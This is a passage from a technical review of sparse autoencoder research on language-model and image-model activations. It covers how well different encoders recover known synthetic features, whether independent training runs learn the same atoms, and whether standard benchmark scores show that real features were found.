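Nelson and colleagues, whose theorems concern agreement between training runs, also tested whether better encoders increase that agreement. They compared four versions of an autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents and k = 40:

- TopK, the standard version.
- Signed codes, which keep the 40 largest values regardless of sign.
- Signed codes with a penalty that pushes atoms likely to be active together towards being perpendicular.
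- The same with a five-step encoder, which starts from z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with the 40 largest entries of Sz + W(x − b), where S and W are learned.

The five-step encoder is a learned relative of iterative thresholding, in which S would be I − ηDᵀD and W would be ηDᵀ.

Each synthetic data point was a noise-free sum of 40 of 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with Gaussian coefficients. The features were either random or clustered so that some were similar to each other. The real activations came from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. Nelson and colleagues matched the atoms of independently trained copies, then divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. They also recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, using the learned dictionaries.

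| Data | Version | Squared error | Overlap of active latents | Overlap with matching pursuit | Similarity of matched atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| | Signed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| | Signed + penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| | Signed + penalty + five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Clustered features | TopK | 0.357 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
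| | Signed | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| | Signed + penalty | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| | Signed + penalty + five steps | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| | Signed | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| | Signed + penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| | Signed + penalty + five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
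| | Signed | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| | Signed + penalty | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| | Signed + penalty + five steps | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

On random features, the overlap rose from about 8 shared latents out of 40 to nearly all of them. Part of this gain came from how the data was generated. Half of the true coefficients are negative, so a non-negative code needs two atoms per feature, or 8,192 in total, and TopK had only 4,096. The rest came from the five-step encoder. The signed dictionaries were already good enough for matching pursuit to reach an overlap of 0.91, but their own one-layer encoders reached only 0.487.

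On Pythia, the five-step encoder again had the lowest error, but two runs shared only about 22 of their 40 active latents, compared with about 23 for TopK and about 31 for signed codes alone. The average difference between two runs' codes, relative to the codes' length, was 0.297 for the five-step encoder, 0.492 for TopK and 0.212 for signed codes alone. Signed codes alone were the most consistent between runs on both measures, while the five-step encoder was more consistent than TopK only on the second.

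The lower error came with mixed results on other tests. When reconstructions replaced Pythia's activations, the five-step version did the least damage to text prediction, with a loss of 3.906 compared with 3.974 for TopK. It was no better at sparse probing. On a test that removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier by switching off latents, it scored 0.293, compared with 0.381 for TopK.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the reversal to optimisation. The low error shows that the encoder is expressive enough, so they think the remaining difficulty lies in training it. But we would also expect low error and low agreement if several quite different dictionaries fit the activations about equally well. The results for matching pursuit suggest this, because it reduced the overlap for every version on both real models but never on synthetic data. If several codes fit an activation almost equally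 well, small differences between dictionaries can determine which code a search finds. A one-layer encoder has less freedom, so its runs may agree more without being more correct.

A stronger encoder can also reconstruct the data better without learning the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on synthetic data with 16,384 features, and those that used matching pursuit did this by exploiting the overlaps between features. This was less likely in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic experiment because the autoencoder had one latent per feature and the correct k. Language models probably have many more features than the autoencoder has latents, which seems the most likely reason for the reversal. Repeating Nelson and colleagues' synthetic experiment with more features than latents would test this.

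Better search doesn't always reduce agreement between runs on real activations. Choi and colleagues used FISTA throughout training on Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents and roughly 110 active. Initially, 9,767 latents were dead, and matched atoms from different runs had an average similarity of 0.29. Refitting the active coefficients without the L1 penalty removed the dead latents and raised the similarity to 0.84, though 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates. Adding another penalty eliminated the duplicates, with a similarity of 0.81. This supports the view that training is at least part of the problem.

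The ranking on synthetic data therefore predicted the ranking on real activations poorly. It overstated the benefit of the five-step encoder and made TopK look worse than it was, since TopK runs overlapped far more on Pythia than on the synthetic data. A synthetic test can show that an encoder fails under stated assumptions, but this is a reason to reject the encoder only if real activations also meet those assumptions.

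## Do trained autoencoders recover features that are known in advance?

Theoretical work mostly studies the loss, the training and the encoder separately. Experiments on synthetic data can test all three together. The experimenter trains an autoencoder on sums of chosen feature directions, then compares its atoms with those directions. This comparison is impossible on a language model, whose true features are unknown.

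### Measuring recovery

The simplest measure is nearest-atom similarity. For each true feature, it takes the highest cosine similarity with any atom, and researchers report either the average or the share of features above a threshold. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) instead pairs atoms with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. With m latents and n features, it is

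MCC = (sum of |cosine similarity| over the pairs) / min(m, n)

The nearest-atom average and the MCC can differ a lot. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, one atom halfway between them, and a second atom perpendicular to both. The nearest-atom average is 0.71, because it matches both features to the first atom. The MCC uses each atom only once, so it is 0.35. But if there are fewer latents than features, the MCC leaves out the unmatched features. A dictionary whose 4,096 atoms each exactly match a different feature has an MCC of 1 even if the data contain 16,384 features.

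Thresholds also vary between papers. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) counts a feature as recovered at a similarity of 0.7, while Peng and colleagues require 0.9, which means an angle of at most about 26 degrees. When one feature (the child) implies another (the parent), Peng and colleagues remove the parent's direction before comparing the child with an atom. This is sensible because the data may not determine how much of the parent the child's atom should contain.

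Neither measure shows whether a latent fires on the right inputs. Researchers test this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The most discouraging results come from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and switched each feature on independently, with about 20 active on average. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct values for the two settings that are hardest to choose, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

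In the first experiment, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance, which could seem like a reasonable result on a language model.

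In the second experiment, feature frequencies followed a long-tailed distribution, from about 6% of inputs down to 3 in a million. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four explained 71% of the variance.

Recovering 43% of the features is less bad than it sounds. If TopK missed the rarest features, the stated distribution implies that the missing 57% account for only about 1.4% of all feature activations. An autoencoder that found only the most frequent 8% of features would miss about 45% of activations. This large difference makes the equal explained variance stronger evidence against using reconstruction to measure success.

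Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its hard limit on the number of active features per input, which leaves training less room to find alternative representations. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it can't hold for BatchTopK in general, because BatchTopK recovered all the features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's small experiment when L0 was set correctly. They attribute the loss of rare features to the reconstruction objective, since learning those features improves reconstruction only slightly. That explanation is fairly safe.

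The compression probably explains much of this result. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because language-model autoencoders often have 32 or more latents per dimension. But the difficulty of recovering features depends on how much they overlap, and random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in 2,000. In this dataset, a typical feature has a similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour. Random features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would overlap this much only if there were more than 10⁶⁰ of them.

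The number of active features is also high for the space, since 20 in 100 dimensions is proportionally the same as 460 in Gemma-2-2B. If an encoder used the true features as its weights, interference would add or subtract nearly half of a typical feature's strength at each latent. Dozens of the roughly 3,180 inactive latents would then receive a larger input than a typical active one, although only about 20 latents can be active. Under these conditions, the failure of the other autoencoders is not very surprising, and it is impressive that TopK learned the directions at all.

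### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be closer to a language model. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most frequent feature has a target rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. Three properties make it harder than a set of independent features:

- **Hierarchy.** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, two siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
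- **Correlation.** Some features tend to be active together even without a hierarchical link.
- **Superposition.** A typical feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

They recommend training only 4,096 latents, since a real autoencoder presumably has fewer latents than the network has features. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 chip. The benchmark's published scores at an L0 of 25, which is about the true number active among the 4,096 most frequent features, are:

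| Autoencoder | MCC | F1 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.835 |
| L1 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.765 |

Random atoms would have an MCC of roughly 0.15, so all five methods learned a good deal about the features. But none had an MCC close to 1, and an average similarity of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees between an atom and its matching feature. The method with the best reconstruction had the worst F1, and the method with the best atoms and codes had worse reconstruction than three of the others.

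The best setting can also depend on which measure of quality is used. Reducing L0 from 25 to 20 raised BatchTopK's F1 from 0.73 to 0.82 but left its MCC almost unchanged. A higher L0 generally improved recall and reduced precision. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, MCC rose for every method because strong activations reveal a feature's direction, while F1 fell because weak activations are hard to tell from interference.

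The low F1 scores are mainly due to the weights the autoencoders learned, rather than the limits of a one-layer encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the true labels to train a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and these classifiers had an average F1 of 0.974. Each classifier applies a threshold to a weighted sum, much like a single latent in a one-layer encoder, so an encoder with the right weights could detect nearly all of these features.

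Hedging may be part of the cause, because the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. If so, the autoencoder could get a perfect score only by learning a solution that does not minimize its training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and argue that the field needs methods that learn clean features even when the dictionary is too small.

The Matryoshka result calls for some caution because the dataset suits that method unusually well. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shows that the 4,096 most frequent features all belong to the trees, whose top three levels contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. The Matryoshka autoencoder's nested groups ended at 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. On a language model, nobody would know which sizes to choose. Still, Matryoshka also led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used deeper trees with two children per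 feature, so its advantage doesn't depend on an exact match.

The ranking may depend on other settings, though. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench with k = 20, Matryoshka came last, with an average nearest-match similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, almost the same as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's run at that L0, where its MCC was 0.75. The measures and training settings differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a ranking that changes this much is a poor basis for choosing an architecture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main comparison also didn't include plain TopK, which scored highest in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

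### The Linear Representation Bench and feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues built a much easier test, the Linear Representation Bench. It puts the 1,000 independent features described earlier in 768 dimensions, so there are only 1.3 features per dimension. By default, no two features have a similarity above 0.1. The autoencoders have 16,000 latents, or 16 per feature. This study compares the features with the encoder's weights, while the other studies compare them with the atoms.

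TopK recovered 84.9% of the features, BatchTopK 84.8% and Matryoshka 83.7%. ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none, but this is weak evidence about those architectures because the trained models were barely sparse. They had about 2,800 and 1,600 active latents per input, respectively, while the data had about ten active features.

Tang and colleagues used this benchmark to test feature anchoring, their proposed remedy for losses that many dictionaries can minimise. The user supplies some directions that are already known, assigns each one to a latent, and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

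loss = usual loss + λ × (squared distance of the assigned encoder weights and atoms from the known directions)

Anchoring fixes some features correctly in the hope that this will help the autoencoder find the rest. With 100 of the 1,000 true features as anchors, recovery rose to 87.6% for TopK, 89.4% for BatchTopK and 87.3% for Matryoshka. These figures include the anchors. If all 100 count as recovered, BatchTopK found about 88.2% of the other 900 features, and TopK about 86.3%. So knowing a tenth of the features in advance improved recovery of the rest by only about one to three percentage points.

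Anchoring had no such effect on ReLU and JumpReLU, which still recovered 0%. Recovering the anchors alone would have given 10%, so by this measure the penalty evidently failed to keep even the anchored latents in place. An appendix reports 85.5% recovery for an anchored ReLU autoencoder in the same setting, but with an average best match of 0.292. These two figures can't both be right, because if 85.5% of the matches were above 0.9, the average would be at least 0.77.

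A better choice of k helped more than anchoring did. In a separate experiment, TopK recovered every feature with k = 32, 93.9% with k = 64 and 86.7% with k = 128. With anchoring, the last two figures were 93.4% and 88.0%. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a steeper decline on a smaller synthetic model with 22 well-represented features. TopK recovered all of them with k = 4, but only 53% with k = 6, 23% with k = 9 and 11% with k = 13. Over the same range, the reconstruction loss fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003, so choosing k by reconstruction loss would have selected the dictionary that recovered the fewest features.

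Tang and colleagues also tried anchoring on real data, using image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They didn't know the true features, so they substituted the average embedding of each ImageNet class, such as "African grey parrot". With 30 of these averages as anchors, the share of recovered directions rose from 0% to about 24% for all three types of autoencoder they tried.

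This is weak evidence that anchoring uncovers new features, because the test scores atoms on how closely they resemble class averages, and the anchors are themselves class averages. The 30 anchors make up only 3% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so matches to their own classes can't explain most of the 24%. But the averages weren't centred and probably share a large common component, in which case an atom fixed to one class would also lie close to many others. A fairer test would score only directions unlike any of the anchors.

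Anchoring also requires knowing in advance some of the features that an autoencoder is supposed to discover. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that known directions may be unavailable and that the results depend on their quality. Researchers can calculate such directions from labelled examples, but only for the concepts they thought to label.

### How far the results carry over

An obvious objection to all of these tests is that real activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions.

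Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SynthSAEBench is a lower-bound test, because autoencoders are designed for data of this form and one that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. I think this is right as long as the synthetic data aren't harder than real activations in some other way. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic dataset than theirs would only be more difficult, because real features are correlated. Correlation would make the task harder, but a realistic dataset would also have far more dimensions than their 100, which would make it easier. The failures on SynthSAEBench are therefore stronger evidence against current methods than the failures on Korznikov and colleagues' dataset.

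Those failures show that autoencoders can go wrong when the representation hypothesis is true. But the hypothesis could still be false for language models, in which case both it and the autoencoders would be at fault. So even those failures don't justify Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis".

Success on synthetic data would be even less informative about real activations. An autoencoder returns a dictionary whatever data it receives, so perfect recovery of synthetic features doesn't show whether a language model has features of that kind. SynthSAEBench offers some reassurance because it reproduces patterns found on language models, including Matryoshka's combination of good latents and poor reconstruction. But other kinds of data might produce the same patterns, and nobody knows how many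 features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy the simulation should have.

Korznikov and colleagues go further and call TopK's advantage on synthetic data an artefact of their simplified setup, because partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. This doesn't follow, because they also argue that the standard scores can't be used to tell whether an autoencoder has learned the true features. If so, those scores can't be used to show that TopK's advantage disappears on real activations. TopK's lead on SynthSAEBench, which includes both correlation and hierarchy among features, also counts against the claim.

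To test the assumption that concepts occupy single directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building synthetic models in which concepts occupy curved surfaces or other shapes instead, training autoencoders on each model, and checking which autoencoders behave most like those trained on a language model.

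## Do separate training runs find the same features?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so one way to test an autoencoder is to train it twice on the same model, from different random weights, and compare the dictionaries. If they don't match, at least one is wrong or incomplete. An unmatched atom may still correspond to a real feature, because the model may have more features than the autoencoder has latents, and each run could learn different ones.

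A match is weaker evidence, because a biased loss can lead both runs to the same wrong atom, such as a "jazz" atom that has absorbed part of "music". Starting from the same random seed can also make runs match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think this probably helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

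### Measuring agreement

The recovery measures from the synthetic tests can also compare two learned dictionaries. One can match atoms one to one or to their nearest neighbours and average the similarities, or count the share of latents whose similarity to their match exceeds a threshold. Paulo and Belrose use a strict version of this count. They match the encoder weights and the atoms separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

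The matching rule matters little. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share with nearest neighbours, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the sets of latents matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%. The choice between reporting the average match score and the share of latents above a threshold matters more. If four latents have scores of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only half pass a threshold of 0.7. If all four score 0.75, the average is lower, but they all pass.

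Agreement scores also need a random baseline, because even random dictionaries agree a little. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.14, and this rises with fewer dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK autoencoders on the 128-dimensional activations of a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged while agreement is still within 1.5% of the random level.

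### Two conflicting results

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

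Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses.

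*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too pessimistic. The team trained three copies each of seven types of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. The average matched similarity between copies was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for an L1 autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, the averages were 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for L1.

These results are compatible, partly because 0.82 is an average and 42% is a share. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the average similarity in Paulo and Belrose's experiment was also below 0.82. It was 0.72 among latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 among the rest. The settings probably explain much of the remaining difference. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows and as k rises. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, and for each SAE type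 they reported the setting with the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. The amount of training should have had the opposite effect, since Paulo and Belrose trained for 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training increases agreement.

Even in the more favourable experiment, about a sixth of the TopK latents on Pythia had a matched similarity below 0.58. The rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

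### Is TopK or L1 more consistent?

Paulo and Belrose found that L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 agreed more across training runs than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, as did Chen and colleagues in their comparison with bias adaptation. Song and colleagues found otherwise, probably because their L1 autoencoders had many latents that almost never fired. Such latents get little training, so they stay close to their random starting directions and lower the average agreement across the dictionary.

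L1 is usually the more consistent of the two across training runs on real activations, but it had the lowest feature recovery in SynthSAEBench's main comparison. We would expect this if the L1 penalty pushes different runs towards the same wrong atoms, though the evidence is indirect because the two results come from different data.

Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown. In a synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, agreement tracked recovery, and TopK recovered the features much better than L1 (0.97 against 0.63). When the autoencoder had 160 latents for 80 features, agreement was well below recovery (0.77 against 0.95), because several latents could represent the same feature and different runs used different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features in 20 dimensions, recovery was 0.74 and agreement 0.62.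 But 800 directions in 20 dimensions are so close together that latents with random directions would have a recovery score of about 0.67, so the autoencoder had learned very little about individual features.

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for TopK's consistency, based on Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. They prove that if decoding and re-encoding leaves every k-sparse code unchanged, then the dictionary has a spark above 2k, as the theorem requires. But O'Neill and colleagues use a rank argument to show that no one-layer encoder can meet this condition when k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. The proof is therefore valid but can't explain the behaviour of the autoencoders that Song and colleagues trained on language models.

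### Unstable atoms, similar subspaces

Two runs could also disagree about individual atoms while agreeing about the region those atoms span. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer:

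| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among TopK SAEs, those with better reconstruction were less stable. This trade-off isn't strict, because JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, though at a somewhat higher L0.

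The unstable latents mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents from the reconstruction, then sets of unstable ones four times as large, to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Removing the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and text prediction much less. The descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. The small average effect is only partly reassuring, since a researcher may be looking for a concept that is rare but important.

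To compare the regions, they found the main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms and measured how much of another run's unstable atoms lay within them. The share was nearly as high as for the first run's own atoms. They suggest that the runs learn the same subspace but with different axes.

A synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions, and eight features active at a time, shows how this could happen. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions and reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in one plane and reappeared only about 25% of the time, presumably because many sets of atoms can describe points in a plane about equally well.

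But I doubt this explains most of the instability in GPT-2. The unstable atoms there effectively spanned about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable atoms. Any 450-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction, so two runs were bound to overlap a good deal. Gerasimov and colleagues present the plane as a possible mechanism and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

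They also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. So a shared loss isn't enough to make runs agree. The activations must also have some structure, but it needn't consist of single features, because frequent combinations of features could also produce stable atoms.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new autoencoder from the stable atoms. They pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a little more training, the new autoencoder reconstructed about as well as a normal one and had slightly more readable latents, but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific concepts. The main drawback is that the method requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

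### Does more data help?

More training data makes features more stable, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the limit depends heavily on k. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128. At k = 256 almost none were stable, regardless of the amount of training. The paper also found that a single run could be used to predict fairly well which latents were stable, which would avoid the need to train others.

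*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. A latent has the "same counterpart" if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same reference latent. It is "shared" if the encoder and decoder similarities also both exceed 0.7.

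| Tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | L1: same counterpart | L1: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and several other standard scores did not consistently improve with more data. A researcher who looked only at those scores could stop training long before the atoms stabilized.

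The high counterpart figures are probably misleading. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from the L1 autoencoders, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2,782 and 1,507). This would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. One of these pairs had an average similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, which suggests that latents can be matched because of their shared starting weights rather than a shared concept.

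It is also unclear whether the experiment isolates the effect of data. Ghosh and colleagues say that they held the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which would give the smallest run about 2,400 steps and the reference run about 244,000. They prove that runs on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the data grow, but the proof assumes that the features are identifiable and that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

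### Tying atoms to the data

Another approach is to restrict where the atoms can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be close to a weighted average of real activations:

atom = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N c_N + r

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The c's are fixed points that summarise the data, and r is a small correction whose maximum length the user sets. Using every activation as a c would take far too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use each cluster's average as a c. Training then learns the weights, the correction and an ordinary encoder. The correction is needed because cluster averages lie inside the cloud of data, and some useful atoms may lie nearer its edge.

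On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, this raised the average matched similarity between runs from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while explained variance barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%. Fel and colleagues also tested whether some latent could detect each kind of object in collages of four objects. Archetypal autoencoders with the correction averaged 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. This is a substantial improvement, since always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects. It is also better evidence of recovery than agreement between runs alone.

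The gain in agreement is harder to interpret because the runs may start from identical dictionaries. In the published pseudocode, every run starts with its atoms exactly on cluster averages, in the same order and with no correction, so the starting dictionaries are the same if the clusters are. Ordinary TopK runs start from different random dictionaries. A fairer comparison would start the TopK atoms at those cluster averages too.

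The constraint also produces a more redundant dictionary. Its coherence was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK, so at least two atoms were only about 13 degrees apart. About a sixth of the atoms' total squared length lay along a single direction, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Fel and colleagues regard this concentration as useful structure, but nearly parallel atoms make it harder for an encoder to tell which concept is present. The method also may not transfer easily to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

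## Do the standard scores on language models show that real features were found?

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers score autoencoders on tests that a good one should pass. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight of these tests into what is now the standard suite and ran them on more than 200 autoencoders. A high score is evidence that an autoencoder found real features only if one that had not found them would score lower.

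### What the tests compute

Reconstruction is the simplest test. Besides explained variance, SAEBench reports how well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 0 matches the result with the activations set to zero, and a score of 1 matches the result with the original activations. Suppose the prediction loss is normally 3.0, rises to 12.0 with zeros, and is 3.2 with reconstructions. The score is then (12.0 − 3.2)/(12.0 − 3.0), or 0.98. This is less impressive than it sounds, because zeroing the activations destroys nearly everything the model has computed, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

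Automated interpretability, the readability score from earlier sections, measures how accurately a second model can use a description of a latent to predict which new passages activate that latent. A typical description is "terms related to measurements and quantities".

Sparse probing starts with a labelled concept, such as whether a biography describes a doctor. It finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. With k = 1, high accuracy means a single latent detects the concept.

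RAVEL tests whether an edit to the latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, it copies some of the latents for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris", using a trained mask to choose which ones. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions, and then switches off the latents most important for one class. If switching off the "nurse" latents lowers the accuracy of the "nurse" classifier by 30 points and that of the other three by an average of 5, the score is 0.25.

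In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a biased classifier, for instance on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender. If the biased classifier gets 60% on balanced data, an unbiased one gets 90%, and switching off the latents raises the biased one to 75%, the score is 0.5.

These tests don't all measure the same part of the autoencoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the atoms of a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents, so that each latent fired on its usual inputs but contributed the wrong direction. A second control had entirely random weights and a threshold chosen to match the original autoencoder's L0.

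| Test | Trained | Atoms shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| The same, on 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| TPP, ten latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling did not change the interpretability or probing scores because both depend only on the code. A good score on either can support a claim about when a latent fires, but not about the direction of its atom.

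The random weights did surprisingly well at probing, achieving about two-thirds of the trained autoencoder's improvement over the chance score of 0.5. This is because the test picks the best latents from a very large pool, and among thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues built three null baselines that are harder to beat than fully random weights:

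- In a frozen decoder, the atoms are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
- In a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, while the atoms and thresholds are learned.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues trained each version on 500 million tokens of web text. On Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 latents, they report an explained variance of 0.85 for full training and 0.79 for a baseline. The corresponding scores were 0.90 and 0.87 on interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 on single-latent probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on RAVEL. They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

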